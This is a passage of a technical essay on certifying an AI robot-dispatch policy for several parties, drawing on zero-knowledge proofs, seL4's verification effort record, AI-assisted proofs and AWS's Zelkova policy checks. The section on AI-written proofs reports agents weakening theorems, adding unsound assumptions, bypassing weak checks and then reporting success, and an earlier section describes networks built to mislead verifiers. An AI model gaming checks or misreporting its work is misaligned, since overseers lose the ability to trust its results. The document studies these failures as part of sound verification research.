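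An error in a shared world model affects all the certificates, but the risk doesn't grow with the number of parties. In any run where the model is right throughout, every "always" constraint proved on it holds, however many there are. If five parties used separate models, each with a 1% chance of being wrong somewhere in a run, the guaranteed probability that all five constraints hold could fall to about 0.95.

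The parties also need to know that the certified policy is the one the robots run. They can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of their copy of the policy file and compare it with the hash in the certificate. A match confirms that they have the certified file, but somebody still has to check that the robots run it, and check again after every update.

### When the policy is secret

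The developer may refuse to show the parties the policy, for instance because it is valuable or because its weights reveal something about the patients in its training data. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) presents ZKUNSAT, a protocol that lets a developer show that a resolution proof is valid without revealing it. The developer first commits to every line of the proof, which hides the lines from the party and prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer then shows, without revealing the lines, that each one follows from two earlier ones and that the last is a contradiction. The party learns only the number of steps and the length of the longest line.

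Secrecy requires a lot of memory. Karthikeyan and colleagues tried the protocol on 510 proofs from a 2002 solver competition, all of which a modern solver had found within an hour. With 32 gigabytes of memory, the protocol completed 220 and ran out of memory on the rest. Handling 16 steps at a time raised this to 357, with a time limit of almost seven hours per proof. They expect the protocol to do worse on formulas from recent competitions, because their proofs tend to be much larger.

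ZKUNSAT hides the proof but not the formula, as *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) notes. A formula that describes the policy would therefore reveal it. Luick, Kolesar and colleagues (2023) also hide the formula, for problems that SMT solvers handle. ZKUNSAT also requires the developer to exchange messages separately with every party that wants to check the same result. *ZK-ProVer* (Ke, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this exchange, but Karthikeyan and colleagues report that it can need ten times as much memory.

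Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, come closest to what the hospital needs. The system stays secret, while the constraint and the certificate are public. The developer publishes one commitment to the system, so parties can compare it across their proofs to make sure that they all concern the same one. One of the two methods lists all the states, and the other works with rules whose conditions and effects are linear. These are some of the results for constraints that a network protocol never waits forever:

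| System | States | Method | Developer's time | Party's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a connection | About 780 | Listing states | 75 s | 0.6 s |
| Requesting an address | About 3,600 | Listing states | 35 min | 38 s |
| Opening a connection | About 6,200 | Listing states | Out of memory | Not reached |
| Requesting an address | About 2 million | Linear rules | 26 min | 3 min |

The first method probably couldn't handle the hospital's 10,000 states on the same machine, and the second might need an enormous number of linear rules for a neural network. The privacy officer's constraint would be even harder to verify because it involves pairs of states. Berrang and colleagues also warn that the public certificate can reveal information about the system. In the hospital, a certificate that assigns a number to every state might show where the robots go.

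*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving that small changes to an input don't change a neural network's answer, while keeping the network's weights secret. It handles 2.9 million weights, compared with about 100 for an earlier system. For one image, the ordinary calculation with access to the weights took 0.44 seconds and producing the secret version took 226 seconds. A party's check of the secret version took nearly 10 seconds, about twenty times as long as the ordinary calculation. The cryptographic components used in these tests don't yet hide everything, though Zhong and colleagues expect full secrecy to increase the times by only a small constant factor. The proof covers a copy of the network with rounded numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

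### The same model for every tool

Each party has its own check, so the parties can use different logics and verifiers. Their results still combine even if no single language can express all the constraints, but every tool must model the same system. The results don't combine if one tool treats a step as a second and another treats it as a move, or if one leaves the cleaners' choices open and another picks among them at random.

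Tools can give different results even when they read the same file. The *VNN-COMP 2026* report explains that the competition's original format for constraints had no precise grammar, so each tool interpreted it in a subtly different way. A new version with a formal grammar came out in 2026.

A deeper problem is that many verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding loses the 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and different chips may add them in different orders, so their results may differ.

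*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that this can be exploited. It presents networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such networks could mislead every verifier tested. The insurer could ask for a proof of a slightly lower speed limit to allow for rounding, but that margin might not help against a network designed to mislead the verifier. In a small model, the verifier can avoid the problem by computing the policy's action in every state on the same hardware that the robots use, provided the results are reproducible.

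The competition's earlier rules accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of breaking a constraint, so one tool could prove a constraint while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the original conditions exactly when the organisers run the network themselves. A counterexample whose output misses those conditions by at most 0.0001 earns points but doesn't count against the other tool. The organisers acknowledge that results very close to the limit still depend on software and hardware.

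The hospital could adopt a similar rule and require anyone who reports a violation to supply a run that the others can replay. If nobody supplies one, I wouldn't follow the competition's scoring in treating the policy as safe by default. A party that claims to have a proof should have to supply a certificate.

### Passing evidence between verifiers

Software verifiers exchange evidence as verification witnesses. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) distinguishes correctness witnesses, which typically contain the invariants behind a proof, from violation witnesses, which describe a run that breaks the constraint. A second tool, the validator, checks the witness instead of repeating the whole verification, though it may still have to fill in parts of the argument.

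For hardware, a violation witness lists the inputs and the system's state at every step, so a simulator can replay it. If the constraint requires something to happen eventually, the run in the witness ends by returning to an earlier state. For example, a robot that returns to exactly the same situation without having delivered anything can repeat the same loop forever.

In cooperative verification, tools also share partial results. One verifier might prove that no exit is blocked as long as the lifts are working, and record that condition when it reaches its time limit. Another then only has to check the runs in which a lift fails. Together, the two results cover every run if both tools interpret the condition the same way.

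SRI International's Evidential Tool Bus keeps track of such combinations. Tools contribute claims with evidence for them, and explicit rules define which claims follow from others, though the rules don't strengthen weak evidence. For the hospital, one rule might be that the policy is acceptable if all five parties' claims hold for the same policy file and the same world model. If the insurer used last year's floor plan, the rule wouldn't apply, and the gap would be visible.

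### Reporting results of different strength

The parties will often end up with different kinds of evidence. Suppose the hospital has these three results:

| Party | Evidence | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | A checked certificate | No run of the model exceeds the speed limit | Nothing within the model |
| Patients | 299 simulated deliveries from one situation, all on time | If the probability of an on-time delivery were below 0.99, a result this good would have had less than a 5% chance | All other situations in which a request can arrive |
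| Privacy officer | A complete check of the first 50 steps | No two matching runs look different within 50 steps | Everything from step 51 on |

The hospital should report the three results separately, since there is no sensible way to average them. The report should include the fingerprint of the policy and the version of the world model that all three results refer to. Calling the policy "verified" would be wrong because only the insurer has a proof of its whole constraint. Calling it "95% safe" would also be wrong, because the 95% is how reliably the patients' test catches a bad policy, not the probability that this policy is good, and it has nothing to do with the privacy officer's result.

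Listing what remains open also helps the hospital decide what to check next. If every shift in the model ends within 50 steps, the privacy officer's check covers every run, so it counts as a proof. For the patients, the hospital needs either the exact calculation or a separate test for each of the other situations.

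## The effort record of the seL4 proofs

The largest expense in writing proofs by hand is usually people's working time, which few projects record in detail. The best record comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team in Sydney designed and verified. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 has fewer than 9,000 lines of C code. After proving that this code follows its specification, the team proved further requirements about it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports the labour for each. One team wrote all these requirements, so the record shows how much labour an additional requirement takes, but not how much an additional party would add.

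### One proof that the others build on

The central result is a refinement proof. An abstract specification describes what the kernel may do in response to each event, without fixing how, and the proof shows that the C code never does anything else. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, define this with sets of states. For a system *M*, a starting state *s* and a sequence of events *e*, let *reach*(*M*, *s*, *e*) be the set of observable states that *M* can end up in. The code *C* refines the specification *A* if

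*reach*(*C*, *s*, *e*) ⊆ *reach*(*A*, *s*, *e*) for every *s* and *e*.

In the hospital, a specification might allow any free robot to answer an urgent request, by any route that avoids occupied rooms. A policy refines it by always choosing one of those robots and one of those routes. If the staff prove that no run of the specification puts a robot in an occupied room, they don't need a separate proof about the policy. Refinement preserves every constraint of this kind, because every run of the policy is also a run of the specification.

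| Work on seL4 | Effort |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Refinement proof, including 9 person-years for reusable tools and libraries | 20.5 person-years |
| Proof of integrity | 7.4 person-months |
| Proof of confidentiality | 40.7 person-months |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 person-years |

Integrity means that a program can change only what its permissions allow. The team proved it about the abstract specification in 3% of the time that the refinement proof had taken. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken about ten times as long as the proof about the specification. If so, the refinement proof saves about 67 person-months on each requirement like integrity, and four such requirements save at least as much time as the refinement proof took. Nobody has tested this estimate by proving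 integrity directly about the C code, and Klein and colleagues were assessing a method they had built themselves. They were also specialists who could rearrange the kernel's code to make a proof easier.

Published figures for the effort of the refinement proof differ. Murray and colleagues put it at around 25 person-years. Heiser (2026) gives 11 in *seL4*, excluding the reusable tools. Klein and colleagues expect that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. Their figures for integrity and confidentiality are more reliable, because they reviewed every contributor's work week by week. These counts replaced more conservative estimates in the team's earlier papers.

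### Why confidentiality took longer

Confidentiality, a form of noninterference, took 40.7 person-months, five and a half times as much work as integrity. Only 20.4 of those person-months went into the confidentiality proofs themselves. Another 18.5 went into making the abstract specification deterministic and repairing the earlier proofs, and 1.8 went into changing the scheduler, which decides which program runs next.

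The original specification left some choices open, and programs could observe the outcome of some of them. This does not threaten integrity as long as every option is acceptable. But if the code bases such a choice on a secret, the outcome can reveal the secret, as with the hospital's open dispatch choice.

Murray and colleagues use a version of noninterference strict enough that refinement preserves it. A specification with visible open choices can't satisfy this version, because two runs may differ in those choices alone. So the team had to remove those choices from the specification and prove again that the code refines it.

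The scheduler also leaked information, because its decisions could depend on what other programs were doing. Its replacement gives each isolated group of programs a fixed time slot. The proof still doesn't cover information that leaks through the exact timing of the hardware.

About half of the effort for confidentiality was one-time work. A second requirement that compares runs could reuse the deterministic specification and the scheduler. The confidentiality proof also relied on the integrity proof, so it would have taken longer if it had come first. If each party had to pay for its own proofs, its bill would depend heavily on the order in which the parties arrived.

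The hospital could use refinement if it had a specification of which actions the policy may take in each of the 10,000 states. The verifier would query the policy once per state and check that the chosen action is permitted. Each time engineers retrained the policy, most parties' proofs would still hold as long as the new policy passed this check. The privacy officer's proof would also hold if the specification left no visible choices open.

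The refinement proof is the obstacle to verifying a neural network that reads camera images. seL4's C code followed a detailed design that the team had already verified, but a trained network's weights follow no such design. Without a refinement proof, a filter that replaces every forbidden action with a permitted one could still keep the robots within the specification.

### Changing a verified kernel

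The same record shows how much work it took to restore the proofs after changes to the kernel:

| Change | Size of the change | Work to restore the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day to write | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines several existing ones | A day to design and write | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Faster path for messages between programs | A substantial optimisation | About 5 person-months |
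| Single-use permissions for replying to messages | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the existing design code modified, another 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |

The largest addition took about 32% as much time as the team had previously spent on verification. It barely affected the existing invariants but required many new ones, which every kernel operation had to preserve.

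Adding reply permissions changed about a tenth as much code, yet restoring the proofs took at least half as much work. As with the Linux drivers, the size of an edit was a poor guide to the work it caused. The kernel creates a reply permission when a message arrives and deletes it right after the reply. Creating and deleting permissions is safe only under many conditions, which the team now had to prove for many new situations. Some of these conditions were false in the new situations, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

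As in the taxi experiments, a late party's constraint therefore adds little work if the policy already meets it, but can add a lot if engineers have to change the policy first, especially if the change breaks an invariant that the other proofs use.

The proofs also saved work that the table doesn't show. Testing and early use found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Klein and colleagues report that the code has not needed fixes for implementation bugs since, although such fixes are normally a frequent reason to change code.

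### Longer statements and longer proofs

A requirement's length may help predict how much work its proof will take before anyone starts on it. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large collections, in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. They found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* reports that effort grew in proportion to proof size in nine projects related to seL4. Together, these results suggest that a statement twice as long takes about four times the work to prove.

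The quadratic growth matters more for a single party whose requirement keeps getting longer because its clauses depend on one another than for many parties with unrelated requirements. Applied literally to twenty parties with constraints of equal length, it would strongly favor separate checks, since proving one combined statement would take 400 units of work instead of 20. But the lemmas in the study are ordinary steps in a proof, not lists of unrelated demands, and anyone who had to prove such a list would first split it into its twenty parts.

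Heiser similarly calculates that splitting a system into *k* equal modules could reduce the work to 1/*k*, though he calls this highly optimistic because the modules' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than the original. Little of seL4 can be split this way because its functions depend heavily on one another. The hospital's policy probably has the same problem because it steers all the robots at once.

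The square rule predicts proof length poorly across projects. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) lists the sizes of several verified systems. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, and its proof is 6.9 times as long, which is fairly close to the square of 2.9. But a third system, CertiKOS, has a shorter specification than SeKVM and a proof four times as long.

The post mainly argues that comparing proofs with the length of the *code* is even less informative. A sorting program stays the same whether someone proves only that its output is in order or also that the output contains the same numbers as the input, but the additional requirement makes the proof longer.

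### Proofs written by AI

In April 2025, the same post predicted that nothing really like seL4 would be verified at significantly lower cost any time soon. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since verified xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code, by supervising AI agents (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). They went from the first idea to a finished proof in 102 days and spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the rent for several servers. Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, that is under seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the seL4-specific part of the refinement proof.

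The two kernels aren't equivalent. xv6 includes a file system and runs on several processor cores at once, while seL4's proofs cover only one core. But the xv6 proof doesn't cover confidentiality.

Other researchers have tested AI on seL4's own theorems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports up to 77.6% on another seL4 benchmark. These scores overstate how much of the original labour the models could replace. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave their model each theorem along with the relevant definitions and auxiliary lemmas, which people had to come up with in the original project. In the larger of that project's two refinement steps,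 80% of the effort went into invariants.

The clearest saving of effort is in repairing proofs. The xv6 proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so any edit to the source code can break it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated it for a new version of the kernel 26 times. For the 25 updates they could measure, the median was 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the new code added a check and the specification also had to change. They found that changing specifications was the slowest part of the project, since each change can affect many other files.

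Agents can also help when a change breaks an invariant, as the reply permissions did in seL4. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a garbage collector, a program that frees unused memory. Its old proof assumed that older data never pointed to newer data, which stopped being true once programs could modify old data. OpenAI's Codex proposed requiring instead that the collector keep a record of every pointer from older to newer data, and it helped to repair the proof. Wang decided whether this was the right condition, and a later audit found the outdated assumption still in part of the specification. The report includes no controlled measurement of the time saved.

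Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents were good at proofs once the specification was clear, but poor at finding useful abstractions. When a task was badly defined, an agent could add lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof.

Agents can also make a proof succeed by weakening what it proves. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that they tend to do this, or to add unsound assumptions, to get a proof past the checker. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that tried to bypass weak checks and then reported success. In the xv6 project, a theorem about recovering from crashes turned out to be empty because it assumed every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

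Each party therefore still has to read its own theorem carefully, even if it never looks at the proof. xv6 gives an idea of how much reading that is. Kaashoek and Zeldovich derived two theorems from a general result about the kernel, one about the file system and one about what appears on the screen. Both rely on a standard model of the processor and about 3,000 lines of shared definitions. The file-system theorem adds 994 lines of its own, and the screen theorem adds 1,591. If twenty parties had similar theorems, together they would have 20,000 to 30,000 lines to review in addition to the shared ones, compared with 1.6 million lines in the xv6 proof.

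The shared definitions need testing as well as reading. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests to compare their model of the computer with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. In one case the model's disk handled requests in order, while the emulated disk sometimes didn't, so they had to correct the model and repair the affected proofs. A hospital would have to compare its model with real corridors, where it can't replay a test thousands of times under identical conditions.

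## Amazon's access-policy checks in daily use

AWS uses a tool called Zelkova to check access policies, the documents that state who may use a customer's data and computers. Zelkova serves a great many customers and usually finishes a check in a fraction of a second, whereas the seL4 team spent months or years on each of its proofs. Because Zelkova is part of a running service, its record also covers problems that benchmarks leave out, such as what happens to users when a check takes too long.

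### From a question to a formula

An AWS access policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain actions by certain users on certain resources, sometimes under conditions such as the network a request comes from. The statements combine like Cedar's rules. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that a request needs a matching "allow" and that any matching "deny" blocks it.

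One of their examples is about a university course. Access policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Access policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. For a request by person *p* to read file *r*, the formulas are:

X: (*p* = student ∧ *r* = exam) ∨ (*p* = assistant ∧ (*r* = exam ∨ *r* = answers))

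Y: (*r* is in the folder) ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *r* = answers)

An SMT solver checks whether Y allows everything that X allows by looking for a request that satisfies X ∧ ¬Y. None exists, so X is at most as permissive as Y. Many requests satisfy Y ∧ ¬X, including a request from a stranger on the internet to read the class list.

Customers can write their requirements as access policies too. If the university wants only its own network to reach its files, it writes an access policy that allows exactly that, and Zelkova checks that the policy in use is no more permissive. AWS checks whether a resource is public in the same way, by comparing its access policy with a reference policy.

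An access policy can have many restrictions and still be public. AWS describes one whose restrictions include a user called Alice, a department tag, two-factor authentication and a particular private network address. It is public because any stranger could open an account, name a user Alice and meet all the other conditions. According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024), Zelkova also counts an access policy as public if it admits more than a set number of internet addresses.

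An access condition can also open a resource to everyone if it holds whenever the field it checks is missing. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue whose access policy requires a message's source to be trusted only if the message names one, so anyone can satisfy the policy by sending a message that names no source.

### Wildcards and competing solvers

Access policies can contain wildcards. A star matches any number of characters and a question mark matches exactly one, so `exam*` covers every file whose name begins with "exam". Backes and colleagues report that wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete. Each pattern corresponds to a small automaton, so finding a name that fits some patterns and avoids others is like searching for a single run that satisfies every party's constraint.

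Most patterns don't require such a search. If a pattern has at most two stars, Zelkova can usually translate it into simple tests of how a name begins, how it ends and what it contains. The translation needs care. For example, "abc" begins with "ab" and ends with "bc" but is too short to match the pattern `ab*bc`, so those two tests alone are not enough. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that subtle mistakes in translating Cedar's rules can make an analysis unsound without anyone noticing, and the same presumably applies to Zelkova's translation.

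General-purpose solvers can fail on short questions about more complicated patterns. For example, every string that matches `ab*b*b*b` also matches `a*b*b*b`, because the second pattern is less restrictive, but neither of two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could prove this. AWS therefore built a third solver, which converts the patterns into automata.

Zelkova runs all the solvers at the same time and uses the first answer. In a random sample of a million questions where a matching request existed, Z3 was fastest 959,543 times, CVC4 39,932 times and the automata solver 525 times. At ten million questions of this kind a day, the automata solver would be fastest about 5,000 times. Z3 and CVC4 often would never have finished on the questions where it was fastest. Running all the solvers takes extra computation, since Zelkova discards the work of the slower ones.

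Despite the worst case, Zelkova answered 99% of another million questions within 160 milliseconds.

### From a thousand solver calls a day to a billion

Within five years, the load grew from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion, the figure in the title of Rungta's 2022 talk, *A billion SMT queries a day*. At a tenth of a second each, a billion calls would take one processor more than three years, but the calls are independent, so about 1,200 processors could finish them in a day.

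More recent figures cover more than access policies, so they don't show how much Zelkova's own load has grown since 2022. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that in early 2026 a single solver, cvc5, handled about a billion calls a day for access-policy analysis, checks on AI output and a programming tool. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, from 2026, gives "billions of queries daily" for all the services of Amazon's automated reasoning group.

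One reason for the growth is that AWS services submit the questions on customers' behalf. They do this because, as Rungta explains, an answer is only useful if someone has asked the right question. The storage service S3, for example, checks whether a "bucket", a container for files, is public. According to AWS, S3 rejects any new access policy that would make the bucket public if the owner has turned on the relevant setting. Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) report in *Block Public Access* that this protection already involved checking millions of access policies a day.

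The billion calls also include repeated questions, because IAM Access Analyzer, a service built on Zelkova, rechecks an access policy whenever someone changes it, and also at regular intervals in case it missed a change. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes another check, which compares an edited access policy with the previous version and reports whether the edit grants any new access. The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one.

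### Findings instead of specifications

To ask whether an access policy is correct, a customer first has to define "correct". Access Analyzer avoids this by listing who has access and letting the customer decide whether they should. Suppose an access policy has three statements:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from organisation 2.
- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

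The tool can't try every possible request, because there are 10¹² possible account numbers alone. It only needs to distinguish the values that the access policy mentions. Here that means network A, network B or any other, combined with organisation 1, organisation 2 or any other, which makes nine combinations. Access Analyzer starts with the broadest description, "anyone", and narrows it only where necessary. After six questions to Zelkova, it reports three findings:

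- Anyone on network A has access.
- Anyone from organisation 2 has access.
- Organisation 1 has access from network B.

Every request that the access policy allows falls under at least one finding, so the owner can judge the findings one at a time, and if all three are acceptable, so is the whole access policy. The owner couldn't judge the original statements this way, because a "deny" can cancel part of any "allow". Findings can be slightly too broad, though, as the second includes organisation 2 on network B, which the access policy denies.

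When Amazon tested the method on 165 of the more complicated access policies in use, all but one took less than 0.43 seconds per finding.

A verifier could do something similar for the hospital's staff by listing the kinds of situation in which a robot is in an occupied room. The list would include a nurse walking in on a waiting robot, and the staff could decide whether they meant to forbid that. But for a complicated AI policy, the list might be too long to be useful.

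### When the solvers run out of time

Zelkova stops its solvers after 30 seconds. If none has returned a result by then, S3 treats the bucket as public, because there is no proof that the bucket is private. This protects the data but locks out legitimate users. Rungta points out that this could happen to a customer who hasn't changed anything, just because AWS has installed a new version of a solver.

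AWS wanted to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. On about 15,000 test questions, cvc5 answered some that CVC4 couldn't answer in time, but it timed out on others that CVC4 had answered. A disabled rule for simplifying formulas caused these timeouts. With the rule restored, cvc5 still took two seconds on many easy questions that CVC4 answered in one second. Users have to wait for the check when they change an access policy, so AWS kept CVC4 and added cvc5 alongside it. It now has to maintain both.

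Clark Barrett, who worked on both solvers, told Amazon Science that a change to the code makes results better about 80% of the time and worse 20%. When AWS shuffled the conditions and renamed the variables in its queries, which left the questions the same, some queries took much longer and several timed out.

For 99.999% of the access policies they tested, D'Antoni and colleagues' method took less than three seconds to decide whether the policy was public. At that rate, a hundred million policies would still include about a thousand that take three seconds or longer.

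The effect of a timeout depends on how the check's result is used. AWS says its Trusted Advisor service, which gives customers recommendations, shows a red alert when it can't evaluate a bucket's access policy. The hospital would also have to decide how to handle timeouts. If the insurer's check of an updated policy doesn't finish, parking the robots would satisfy the insurer but delay patients' medicine. A better default is to keep using the previous policy, provided it passed all its checks and the hospital hasn't changed since.

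### Two access policies for one request

Zelkova analyses one access policy at a time, but a request often depends on several. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why analysing each policy separately isn't enough. In their example, Ace, an identity in account 111, asks to read a file in a bucket that belongs to account 222. Ace needs permission from both accounts. The bucket's access policy can name Ace directly, or it can name account 111, whose administrator may then pass the permission on to Ace.

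| Case | Bucket's access policy | Ace's access policy | Zelkova on the bucket's | Zelkova on Ace's | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allows account 111 | None | No | No | Denied |
| B | None | Allows the request | No | Yes | Denied |
| C | Allows account 111 | Allows the request | No | Yes | Allowed |

The two verdicts are the same in cases B and C, but AWS denies the request in B and allows it in C, so no rule that uses only the verdicts can be right in both. The verdicts leave out that in case C the bucket's owner trusts account 111, which has passed its permission on to Ace.

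Barnett and colleagues' tool adds a third question, which is whether the bucket's access policy would allow the request if account 111 had made it. The answer is yes in cases A and C and no in case B. If no statement denies the request, the result is

Ace's allows it ∧ (bucket's allows Ace ∨ bucket's allows account 111).

Separate yes-or-no answers for each policy are enough to decide a single request, but not to answer a question about all possible requests. Suppose Ace's access policy allows reading only during the day, and the bucket's policy allows it only at night. Each policy allows some requests, but no request satisfies both. The tool therefore combines the policies' formulas into one, so that they all refer to the same request.

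This is consistent with the theorem that constraints on a fixed policy split into separate checks, because access policies are part of the system that decides, while constraints are tests of that system. Once all the access policies are in the model, questions about them can be checked separately. One auditor can check whether any outsider can read the files and another whether Ace can, without needing each other's results.

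The hospital would face the same difficulty if its parties' rules controlled the robots directly. Suppose a filter lets a robot into the pharmacy only if the pharmacy trusts the robot's ward and the ward has authorised the robot. The verifier must then model how the filter combines the two rules, which it can't do by checking each rule alone.

Barnett and colleagues tested their model of these combinations on about 1,500 generated cases. Its results matched the real engine's every time, but the tests revealed two situations that AWS's documentation didn't cover correctly. The number of cases can grow quickly with the number of documents. Each document can allow a request, deny it or not address it, so seven documents make 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations.

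The joint analysis itself is still fast. Across a million requests, the median time was 182 milliseconds, and 99% took at most 349 milliseconds. The tool receives about two million requests a week. Amazon uses it to see who can reach sensitive data and to check that proposed organisation-wide rules won't block access that applications need. Customers can now get a similar analysis through Access Analyzer, which AWS extended in 2025 to evaluate several access policies together.

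### How far the figures carry over to AI policies

Answering a billion small queries about many customers' documents is very different from checking a billion constraints on one complex policy. The 165 complicated access policies in Amazon's test had a median length of 91 lines. Each query also concerns a single request and involves no sequence of events or world model. The insurer's speed limit is roughly comparable to such a query, but the patients' deadline is not.

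In Amazon's experience, the size of a question matters more than the number of questions. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* reports more than a billion solver uses a day, including quick security checks and large questions about code and hardware. The large questions are at the limit of what current solvers can handle.

This record doesn't include the privacy officer's kind of constraint. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies* (2026) reviews Zelkova, Barnett and colleagues' tool, and related work, and finds no earlier method that verifies how information can flow under such access policies. Showing that a stranger can't open a file doesn't show whether someone who can open it might pass its contents on.

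Nearly all the performance figures come from Amazon, which sells the services. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (Kaushik, 2022) gives an outside view, based on building a simplified version from the original paper. Kaushik argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this kind of problem, and that broad requirements are hard to write as comparisons between access policies. Amazon's record can't settle the first claim without data on how many dangerous access policies simpler checks would have missed.

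The figures also leave out the work of agreeing on the rules. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (Werner, 2026), Cook, an Amazon vice-president, calls this one of the field's biggest challenges. Complex rules often contain subtle contradictions that people notice only when they try to agree on what the rules mean. Cook says this happened even inside Amazon, when staff tried to settle the exact meaning of AWS's access policies. A hospital's insurer and patients' association would probably find agreement harder, since they don't share an employer.

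### Checking what AI systems write

AWS now also uses cvc5 to check AI output. Its Automated Reasoning checks test whether a chatbot's answer complies with an organisation's rules, for instance whether advice on planning permission matches the city's regulations. Amazon says the checks are "up to 99%" accurate, but even at 99%, ten answers in every thousand would get the wrong verdict. The errors probably come mainly from translating ordinary language into logic, which Cook lists among the biggest challenges.

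These checks examine answers one at a time, after the AI system produces them, so the amount of work depends on how many answers the system gives, not on how many situations it could face. As with Cedar's filters, the size of the neural network doesn't affect this work. But even a large number of correct answers doesn't prove that the next one will follow the rules.
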